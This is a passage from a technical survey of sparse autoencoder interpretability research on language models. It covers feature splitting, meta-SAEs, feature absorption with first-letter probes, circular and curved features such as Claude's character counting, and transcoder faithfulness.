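They also used a meta-SAE to follow a split. In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger dictionary, it split into seven latents, including "talk" as a noun, "talk" at the start of a sentence, and "talk" in phrases like "let's talk about". The ones they describe all kept the meta-latent for talking, and most added others, such as one for imperative verbs. They suspect that this pattern comes mostly from training the meta-SAE on the latents of all eight dictionaries together, rather than from the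 larger dictionary assembling compounds. Directions close to those of small dictionaries occur in dictionaries of several sizes, so they appear more often in the training data, which favours giving each of them its own meta-latent.

### Does the network use the parts?

A decoder direction can decompose even if the network uses the latent as a unit. Suppose GPT-2 has a separate feature for Einstein, which later layers read as a whole. That feature should still make words about physics more likely, as features for other physicists do. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that features with similar effects have similar directions. If they are right, these features would share a component, which a meta-SAE would find and someone would label "scientist". We should therefore expect decomposable directions whether larger dictionaries find finer features or build compounds.

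The Einstein latent is awkward for the compound explanation in another way. According to the post, its highest similarity with any latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary is 0.39, so it would count as novel relative to that dictionary under the paper's threshold of 0.7. It may well share components with "scientist" and "famous person" and still carry information of its own. The post makes the same point, that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents".

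One commenter objected that even an ideal dictionary might have a smaller, lossy meta-SAE, as long as discarding rare properties added little error. Someone replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but was not sure that such a dictionary was possible or even desirable. That standard seems too strict for a network whose concepts are related to one another. Bart and colleagues don't claim that meta-latents are the network's true parts. They point out that a meta-SAE may learn common combinations of combinations, and that one as large as the original SAE would learn the same latents again.

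Interventions are better evidence, and the post reports a small one. Replacing the Tokyo latent in GPT-2's dictionary with the Paris latent made the model favour France, French, Europe and the euro in sentences about Tokyo. The researchers then changed only some meta-latents, removing those for cities, Japan and names starting with T, and adding one for Romance languages. The model now favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

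So the meta-latents' directions do affect the output, and in a finer-grained way than whole latents do. But the researchers found this edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and it only just worked, with Japan's lead over France in log probability falling from 5.8 to 1.0. Another successful edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for words containing "us", and the researchers found the obvious explanation unsatisfying. Because the experiment used only three cities and searched over combinations, it is weak evidence that GPT-2 stores a city as a sum of these parts.

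### No canonical set of units, and the case for one

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They argue that SAEs don't provide such a set. The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that the latents of large ones are not atomic. Uniqueness has more support, since 94% of latents had a close match in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size. The research group EleutherAI compared SAEs trained from different random starts and suggests that such stability may depend on the type of SAE. It cites earlier findings that SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty are fairly stable.

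They advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. On eight classification datasets, they tested how well a single latent could detect a labelled property, such as the language of a text, and the best size differed between datasets. They also tried to remove one concept without disturbing others by switching off the relevant latents. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse at this, though not at every increase in size. The advice makes sense for someone who wants to detect or remove a concept, because they can test which size works, but it gives less guidance to someone who wants to know how the network computes.

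The study covers two language models and no very large SAEs, and it leaves open whether canonical units exist. One way to investigate is to check whether the number of latents in use levels off as dictionaries grow. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) did this for small networks trained on parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. The measured number of features levelled off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough but kept growing when it was weak. The paper attributes this growth to splitting. The incentive to form compounds weakens along with the penalty, so it can't easily explain the growth, and splitting probably has more than one cause.

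*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that the number of active latents in language model transcoders grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size between about 4,000 and 32,000. A method that decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations used 6,500 to 7,000 components regardless of how many were available. This plateau suggests that describing the network doesn't require an ever longer list of parts, although it doesn't show that these components are the right ones.

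Peng and colleagues offer the most direct challenge to Leask and colleagues by defending the idea of atomic features. They prove that, under certain assumptions, larger sparse dictionaries recover more of a fixed set of features, starting with the most common. The assumptions include a suitable L0 and, in the basic version, that for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. If these assumptions hold for real networks, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.

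They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Their theory also predicts that general latents lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the general concept and its special cases. They checked hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and one of the two largest dictionaries recovered each level best. Some general concepts faded at intermediate sizes and then came back.

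This is good evidence that dictionaries do not simply become more fragmented as they grow. It does not directly contradict the GPT-2 results, because a dictionary can keep most of its old latents and still use much of the added space for compounds. The models were also of a different kind. The sparsity incentive is present at every size, so a compound of two features that usually occur together could also survive in every dictionary.

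### When two latents count as the same feature

All these comparisons depend on a rule for matching latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two decoder directions, as in stitching. Activation similarity measures whether the latents fire on the same inputs with similar relative strength:

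$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

where $f_j$ and $f_k$ are the activations of the two latents. Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed.

These measures can disagree completely. Two latents can have identical decoder directions but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but always fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that both can happen even when the dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

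When a latent splits, the choice of similarity measure can determine whether the new latents match the old one. Suppose a latent splits into $n$ latents that keep its direction and divide its inputs so that each gets an equal share of its energy (the average squared activation). The decoder similarity between the old latent and each new one is 1, but the activation similarity is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.5 for a split into four. At a threshold of 0.7, all four would match the old latent by direction and none by activation. If the output depends linearly on the activations, causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity, so it would also be at most 0.5, even though each new latent pushes the output in the same direction as the old one.

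Leask and colleagues checked that the two measures agreed for their two smallest SAEs. Among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variance in activation similarity. But those SAEs differ in size by only a factor of two, which leaves little room for a latent to split many ways. The agreement might not hold between dictionaries of 768 and 98,304 latents.

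Suvorikova and colleagues propose matching latents by degree rather than yes or no. They distribute each latent's energy among the latents of the other dictionary using optimal transport, a method that moves one distribution onto another while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. Here, the distance between two latents is greater the less similar they are. In two dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories, they found a pair of latents that both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 99% of one latent's energy went to the other, where it made up only 55% of the total. The narrower latent therefore lies almost entirely within the broader one, which a single similarity score would not show. These shares depend on the texts and the similarity measure used, and they do not show that the two latents mean the same thing or affect the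 output in the same way.

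## Feature absorption when one concept implies another

When a latent splits, its inputs often divide into groups that a person can name, such as capital and lowercase letters. Sometimes, though, the general latent remains and keeps its label, but stops firing on a few inputs where a narrower latent fires instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) called this feature absorption and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

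Absorption involves two concepts, one of which implies the other. For example, if a word is "short", it starts with S. The more general concept, "starts with S", is the parent, and "short" is the child.

### Two dictionaries with the same reconstruction

Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the parent and the child. The activation is $p + c$ for "short" and $p$ for other words that start with S. It is never $c$ alone.

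In one dictionary, the parent latent has decoder direction $p$, the child latent has decoder direction $c$, and both fire on "short". In the other dictionary, the child latent's decoder direction is $p + c$. The parent latent has the same decoder direction $p$ in both, but in the second dictionary its encoder computes $(p - c)\cdot x$, which is 1 when $x = p$ and 0 when $x = p + c$, so it does not fire on "short".

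| Input | Activation | Separate latents (parent, child) | L0 | After absorption (parent, child) | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word | $p$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | $p + c$ | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Any other word | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, with zero squared error. They differ only in sparsity, because the dictionary with absorption has one fewer active latent on every "short".

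Chanin and colleagues also considered the solutions in between. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption), with encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$:

$$e_p = p - \delta c, \qquad e_c = c, \qquad d_p = p, \qquad d_c = c + \delta p$$

On "short", the parent latent has an activation of $1 - \delta$ and the child latent has an activation of 1, so the reconstruction is

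$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

whatever the value of $\delta$. If the child occurs on a fraction $q$ of inputs, the average sum of activations falls by $q\delta$. L0 doesn't improve until $\delta$ reaches 1, but the L1 penalty falls all the way there, so gradient descent has a slope to follow.

This derivation lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which slightly overstates how much absorption lowers the loss in most SAEs. With unit-length directions, the activations on "short" add up to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. The derivation shows that absorption lowers the loss within this family of solutions, but it doesn't prove that training reaches the absorbed solution.

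The absorbing latent is a compound latent, but unlike "blue square" it needs no extra latents. A dictionary with a blue-square latent still needs latents that cover blue circles and red squares. The compound for "short" replaces the child's own latent, because "short" never occurs without its first letter. Limiting the size of the dictionary therefore doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, as long as the child has a latent at all.

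### A toy model with four features

To see whether training finds the absorbed solution, Chanin and colleagues built data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

They then made the second feature occur only when the first was also present, still on 5% of inputs. The SAE now learned the absorbed solution for those two features, while the latents for the other two remained correct. Since the second feature's frequency hadn't changed, its dependence on the first must have caused the absorption. For this pair, absorption lowers the average sum of activations from 0.30 to 0.25 (ignoring the length of the decoder direction).

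Features in a language model presumably vary in strength, which makes full absorption less accurate. The absorbing latent has only one activation, so it scales $p$ and $c$ together and can't get both right when their proportions change. In a version of the experiment with a variable parent, the parent latent fired weakly to make up the difference. Its activation was 1.00 when the parent feature occurred alone at full strength, 0.22 when the child was also present, and zero when the child was present and the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a similar "soft" form in its evaluations of SAEs, where a stronger child latent tends to go with a weaker parent latent even when both fire.

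Absorption can occur even when the child concept doesn't always imply the parent. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent's activation still dropped to 0.67 when the child was present. Absorption also showed up clearly in a variant of the TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, because silencing the parent frees a slot for another latent that reduces the error.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

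Finding absorption in a language model requires a concept whose correct value is known for every input. Chanin and colleagues used a word's first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2b a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. They studied the residual stream at the new word, using Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The measurement has five steps.

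1. For each letter, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activation whether the word starts with that letter. The probe shows whether the information is present, regardless of what the SAE does with it.
2. They pick the latents that stand for the letter using a k-sparse probe, a classifier that can read only $k$ latents. They start with one latent and add more as long as each addition raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision (how many of the detections are right) and recall (how many of the letter's words are detected).
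3. They collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the chosen latents fires.
4. For each of these words, they estimate how much setting each latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter over the average of the others.
5. They count the word as absorbed if the most important latent leads the next one by at least 1.0 on that measure and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the linear probe.

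The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

The 0.03 threshold keeps ordinary feature splitting from counting as absorption. In one dictionary, lowercase "l" and capital "L" had separate latents. Adding the second raised F1 by about 0.08, while further latents added less than 0.01 each. Someone who knows both labels can still tell which words start with L, so the method treats both as latents for that letter. Chanin and colleagues chose all three thresholds by inspecting examples and report that a fairly wide range of values works about equally well.

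The main example comes from a dictionary for layer 3 with an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 typically does on the words it detects, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

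Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The effect was no longer significant if the probe's direction was removed from the latent beforehand. This is good evidence that the model uses the general first-letter direction for "short", even though the dictionary's general latent does not activate.

### Larger and sparser dictionaries absorb more

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other small models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and rose as L0 fell, with no obvious pattern across layers. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a blog post that was not peer reviewed, Jakub Dvořák reports an average rate of 3.2% for the 16,000-latent dictionaries at layer 12 of the same model, with 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0%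 at an L0 of 445.

A higher L0 therefore reduces absorption, but it also makes the letter latents fire on more wrong words. In the sparsest dictionaries, the latents were precise but missed many words. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though no SAE matched the linear probe. Both ranges are well below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for detecting concepts, and the best L0 differed even between letters, so it probably depends on the concept.

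The effect of width could still fit Peng and colleagues' account, in which general latents fade and then return as dictionaries grow, because 65,000 latents may be an intermediate size for Gemma-2-2b.

These rates are probably underestimates. The method doesn't count words for which several latents share the absorption, or words on which the letter latent fires weakly instead of not at all. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will give its answer, so changing the original word's activation has little effect.

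### A good label and a false rule

The words on which latent 6510 fires fit the label "starts with S", but the latent doesn't fire on every word that starts with S. It doesn't fire on "short", because the dictionary happens to have a separate latent for that word. Spelling doesn't predict these exceptions. Predicting the next one would require knowing which other words have their own latents.

Label tests can easily miss this. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes a latent that fires on 95% of tokens starting with S but fails to fire on an arbitrary 5%. If one token in ten starts with S, then about one in 180 of the tokens on which the latent is silent starts with S, contrary to the latent's label. A test that uses a hundred random silent tokens has a better than even chance of including none of these exceptions.

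Absorption also makes an explanation of the computation longer. Suppose someone traces how the model names first letters and finds that the S latent raises the score of "S". That account fails for "short", where the letter comes from a latent whose label doesn't mention spelling. A complete account would have to include every absorbing latent. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted about 79 absorbing latents per letter in a TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40. Of these, 26 accounted for half of the absorbed tokens.

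At least for "short", there is direct evidence that the network has a general feature, which the dictionary has partly replaced with a list of words. For the split latents in the previous section, it was unclear whether the network had such a feature.

The exceptions probably affect interventions too. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that the model names by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This often worked with the best dictionaries, but the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off the S latent does nothing on a word where it is already off, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. Anyone who relied on a single latent to detect something like deceptive behaviour would face the same problem.

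### Are the absorbing latents really children?

The parent and child account assumes that we have the right concepts. Zhang and colleagues challenge this assumption with 36 SAEs trained on a Gemma model. They found 7,067 absorbing latents, none of which fired only where its parent latent did. This follows almost automatically from the definition, since a latent counts as absorbing only if it fires where its parent does not. The stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens on which the absorbing latents fired did not start with the letter in question.

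In one dictionary, the latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens that start with that letter. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and one of them absorbed 306. That latent fired on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56% start with "s". The rest contain "st" somewhere else, as in "RestController", so a better label is "contains st". Many other absorbing latents responded to a word and its translations, such as "love" and "amor".

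"Contains st" doesn't imply "starts with S", so the derivation above doesn't cover this case. Silencing the S latent on "stasis" still means one fewer active latent. But if the "st" latent includes the full first-letter direction, it also wrongly adds that direction on "RestController", which starts with R. The loss then involves a tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction error, as it does for other compounds.

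The letter latents do not quite match their labels either. They fired on 25–90% of tokens with the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3–27% of tokens with it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues suggest that "the letter near the start" is a better description. This makes the human concept a less exact standard, but it doesn't explain the exceptions, because the latent doesn't fire on "stasis", which fits both descriptions.

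### What the metric needs

The absorption rate also depends on the probe used to decide which of the letter latent's misses count as candidates. Zhang and colleagues found that only 19% of the tokens missed by a letter's latent were absorbed, although the figure was 50–71% in the larger and sparser TopK SAEs. Many of the other misses were non-English words whose first letter the model represents only weakly. Some very sparse ReLU SAEs had no latent for the letter at all. *HiPACE* (2026) separates the question of whether a dictionary contains a latent for the parent from whether that latent misses some of the parent's cases, which is what Chanin and colleagues' metric measures.

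Karvonen and colleagues changed the metric so that it works at every layer and also detects partial absorption and absorption by several latents. Instead of measuring effects on the model's answer, their version measures how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. For latent $i$, with activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the share is

$$\frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot u)}{x \cdot u}$$

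where $u$ is the probe's direction. This makes the result depend more heavily on the probe, because the metric no longer checks whether the model uses that direction.

Dvořák compared the two methods on another property, capitalization. The projection method reported absorption on 12% of candidate tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation method found none among 727 tokens in Gemma-2-2b and none among 273 in the larger Gemma-2-9b, even though the larger model identified capitalized words with 91% accuracy. Dvořák suspects that the SAE spreads capitalization over several latents, so that no single one replaces the main latent. This is a small effect on one property, but it suggests that a projection score alone is weak evidence of absorption outside spelling. But the ablation method partly measures how well the model does the task, since its absorption rate for first letters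 rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%.

Both methods need someone to name the concept and label examples first, so neither can search a whole dictionary for absorption that nobody suspects. An alternative is to look for pairs of latents where one fires only when the other does, but *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this finds false parents, such as a latent for time words whose supposed child fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". This search would also miss full absorption, where the child latent fires and the parent latent does not. Chanin and colleagues suggest comparing each latent's encoder with its decoder, since an absorbed parent's encoder subtracts the child's direction while its decoder does not. They caution that a mismatch can have other causes.

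## Continuous quantities cut into many separate features

Most examples so far have been properties that an input either has or lacks, such as starting with S. Networks also represent quantities, such as a date, a temperature or a position in a line of text, often along a curve. A sparse dictionary tends to cover such a curve with many latents, each firing on one stretch of it.

A curve of this kind is a single feature that needs more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes divides it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might divide this way, but a circle doesn't, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position. The team found circles for the days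 of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

### A clock with twelve latents

Suppose a network stores the time of day, $t$ hours after midnight, as a point on a circle:

$$x(t) = (\cos 15^\circ t,\; \sin 15^\circ t)$$

Each hour is 15 degrees, so 24 hours make a full turn. A dictionary covers the circle with twelve latents, all correctly labelled "midnight to 2 a.m.", "2 to 4 a.m." and so on.

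Now suppose the network adds six hours to the time. In terms of the latents, this is a list of twelve transitions: "midnight to 2 a.m." leads to "6 to 8 a.m.", "2 to 4 a.m." leads to "8 to 10 a.m.", and ten more. On the circle it is a quarter turn, which sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(-x_2, x_1)$ wherever the point is. Adding $c$ hours is a rotation by $15c$ degrees:

$$x(t+c) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 15^\circ c & -\sin 15^\circ c \\ \sin 15^\circ c & \cos 15^\circ c \end{pmatrix} x(t)$$

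A list that covers every even number of hours has $12 \times 12 = 144$ entries. With 24 latents and every whole number of hours, the list grows to 576 entries, while the rotation rule stays the same size.

The list also fails for smaller steps. If the network adds one hour, a time in "2 to 4 a.m." can stay in that interval or move to "4 to 6 a.m.", and the label doesn't determine which. Narrower intervals only move this problem to smaller steps. A point between two decoder directions activates both latents, and their relative strengths can give its exact position, but the labels describe only the intervals.

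Someone who knows how clocks work can put the twelve labels in order. The decoder directions also show the order, since neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87 and opposite ones have −1. Finding the order is harder when nobody has recognised the quantity yet.

### Why a dictionary divides the curve

Four latents are enough for a circle, two for each axis, because a latent can add its direction but can't subtract it. More latents reduce the sparsity penalty. If $n$ latents are evenly spaced and the two nearest ones reconstruct each point exactly, the average sum of activations is

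$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. As with compound latents, it can't fall below the length of $x$, which is 1. A one-layer encoder can only approximate these activations, but the incentive is similar. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

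("Manifold" is the general word for a curve, a surface or a similar smooth shape.)

When a dictionary uses more latents to cover a common curve finely, it has fewer left for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this by assuming that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a curve with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, curves take up a growing share of the dictionary as it gets larger. In a simulation with one such curve, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, below all their rough estimates of $\alpha$ (0.07 to 0.7).

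But all the points on these shapes had the same length. When the length varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a latent isolates a narrow arc by firing only above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent fires within 26 degrees of its direction on points of length 1, within 63 degrees on points of length 2, and never on points of length 0.5.

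Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic, and they leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way. Few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries had an almost parallel neighbour, which is some evidence against very fine coverings there.

### How Claude counts characters

The most detailed study of a curve inside a language model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without character counts, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. To study this, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

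In a dictionary of 10 million latents, the researchers found ten that track the character position in the line. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the intervals get wider further along the line. Two or three are active at a time. When they averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. The ten latents reconstructed this curve closely, with slight kinks near their decoder directions.

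The curve affects the model's output. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line. Changing the activation in only the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

The model stores the count along a curve, even though a linear probe also predicted it well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve is more useful than a straight line because it keeps 150 counts distinguishable without very long vectors, and because the model can rotate it, which makes two quantities easy to compare.

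The comparison happens in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and earlier tokens' vectors by another, and it reads most from the earlier tokens whose results best match the current token's. Here, the current token's vector encodes the character count and the last line break's vector encodes the line width, each as a position on its own curve. The head's matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so the match is best when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

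One head can't measure the remaining space precisely; the first head described, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads turn the curves by different amounts, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values in the relevant range. Later in the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real data, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

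### The cost of describing it latent by latent

The same head can also be described by the interactions between latents. One of the strongest was between "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" and "the current character count is 35–50". If ten latents covered each quantity, a full description would need up to 100 interaction weights for each head. The geometric description needs two curves and an offset for each head.

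Gurnee and colleagues write that the activities of the ten latents describe the count completely, apart from reconstruction error, and that discrete features may give a true description of the model's computation. They criticize this description for breaking the model into many small pieces, which makes a reader's understanding of it needlessly complicated. They call this a "complexity tax".

They also needed the latents to find the curve. They had first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities the model kept separate or at which tokens it stored them. This is a strong argument for starting an investigation with a dictionary.

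But correct labels were hard to get. The researchers saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they couldn't tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. They could do so only by measuring the latents on the synthetic text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication on open models, similarly found that automatic labels often miss the role of such latents in counting. A label like "characters 35 to 55 of the line" therefore comes from researchers who already knew which quantity to vary.

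Larger dictionaries divided the curve into intervals very similar to those in smaller ones, but some latents also split by line width. Of three latents that fired at about 20 to 45 characters, one fired at all widths, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly near the end of the line. The last two look like compounds of position and width.

### Do SAEs capture whole curves?

Bricken and colleagues' standard SAE and its successors could, in principle, represent a curve more compactly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say that an SAE captures a curve if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. The group should be no larger than the number of dimensions the curve occupies (two for a circle, three for a helix). The alternatives are shattering, in which each latent fires on its own section of the curve, and dilution,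 in which several overlapping latents fire at each point and no small group covers the whole curve.

They first tested this on synthetic data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active per input. Capture was best with about four active latents and got worse with more, as redundant latents began to fire on the same points. Even the best setting can't have captured everything, since an input made from four circles would need at least eight active latents by this definition.

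For real data, they trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most had an L0 of 64, 128 or 256. They analysed nine quantities and concepts, including temperature, age, colour, days of the week (a circle) and years (a helix). For each one, they selected the latents that explained the most variance and measured how the reconstruction improved as they added more.

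On average, the reconstruction kept improving until the group had many more latents than there were dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute these shapes instead of capturing them. Their standard is a little strict, because latents can't subtract, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three. But if two latents per dimension are enough, as in Michaud and colleagues' experiments with varying lengths, this accounts for only a small part of the excess.

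The results for years are less discouraging. Most SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which fire once every ten years, and others that indicate the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 can be reused across decades, much like the digit latents for the four-digit codes. An SAE can therefore divide a curve in a partly compositional way, even though it doesn't capture the curve with a small fixed group of latents.

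Intervening on one latent at a time also moves activations off the curve, because adding more of a latent moves an activation in a straight line. On the clock, adding the 6 a.m. direction to midnight reaches 4 a.m. only when the vector has doubled in length, and it never quite reaches 6 a.m. When Bhalla and colleagues instead moved activations along the curves, for example from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. They suggest that leaving the curve is why steering with single latents is often unreliable.

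### Grouping the latents afterwards

A defender of SAEs can reply that nothing important is missing, because a fine enough covering reconstructs every point accurately and a later step can group the latents and recover the curve.

The first part of this defence holds up fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues' ten latents reconstructed 150 counts with little error. Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE and found that their latents generally matched poorly, but the latents' activations on a given curve were closely aligned. The dictionaries preserved much the same geometry but divided it differently.

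Grouping latents is less reliable. Engels and colleagues found the circles for days and months by linking latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold, then reconstructing activations from one connected group at a time. Bhalla and colleagues tried decoder similarity on Llama and found that it did not separate the latents for colours, days and temperature. This could happen when too few latents cover each curve. If $n$ latents are evenly spaced around a circle, the similarity between neighbours is $\cos(360^\circ/n)$, which is 0.87 for twelve latents, 0.5 for six and zero for four.

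Bhalla and colleagues had more success with patterns of firing. They fitted an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, to whether each latent was on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$):

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. With the other latents held fixed, $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A large positive or negative $J_{ij}$ suggests that the two latents belong to the same curve, since latents for separate intervals rarely fire together.

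This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and it found a previously unknown group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The comparison with decoder similarity covered only three latents for each of three concepts, and the researchers had used labelled data to choose those latents. Dilution also makes the groups harder to find, because it mixes positive and negative values of $J_{ij}$. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping "a workaround, not a solution" until there are dictionaries built to find such shapes directly.

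Even a perfect group of features recovers only the order and the distances, not the operation the network performs. Gurnee and colleagues found the rotation by examining the attention heads' weights, and another model turned out not to use the rotation expected from its geometry.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than turning August halfway round the circle on which it stores months. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state into an ordinary addition problem, it output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Before converting the sum to a month, the model also represented 3 and 15 differently, although both mean March.

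The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They use circles too, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Neither a list of month-to-month transitions nor a rotation of the month circle would describe the model's steps, though both would give the right answers.

Engels and colleagues had concluded from interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for this task. Llama 3 8B is closely related to the model in the later study. Both findings could be right, because changing the circle would still change the answer if the model reads the starting month from the circle before converting it to a number.

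## Transcoders that replace a computation with a lookup table

A description can get the right answers by the wrong steps, as rotating the circle of months does. This does more harm in a transcoder, because a transcoder is supposed to model a computation. It can reproduce an MLP's outputs accurately by steps that the MLP doesn't take.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely a replacement's mechanism matches the original's. He compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same ordered list. In his view, an SAE with accurate reconstructions and latents that each have one meaning validly describes what the activations contain. It may make the later computation hard to follow, but it isn't misleading. A transcoder can meet the same two standards and still be misleading, because its steps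 might produce different outputs from the original's on inputs unlike the training data.

Olah distinguishes unfaithfulness from a lack of simplicity. A description that uses ten latents for one curve is more complex than it needs to be, but it can still be true. He considers unfaithfulness more serious, although he expects it to be a matter of degree.

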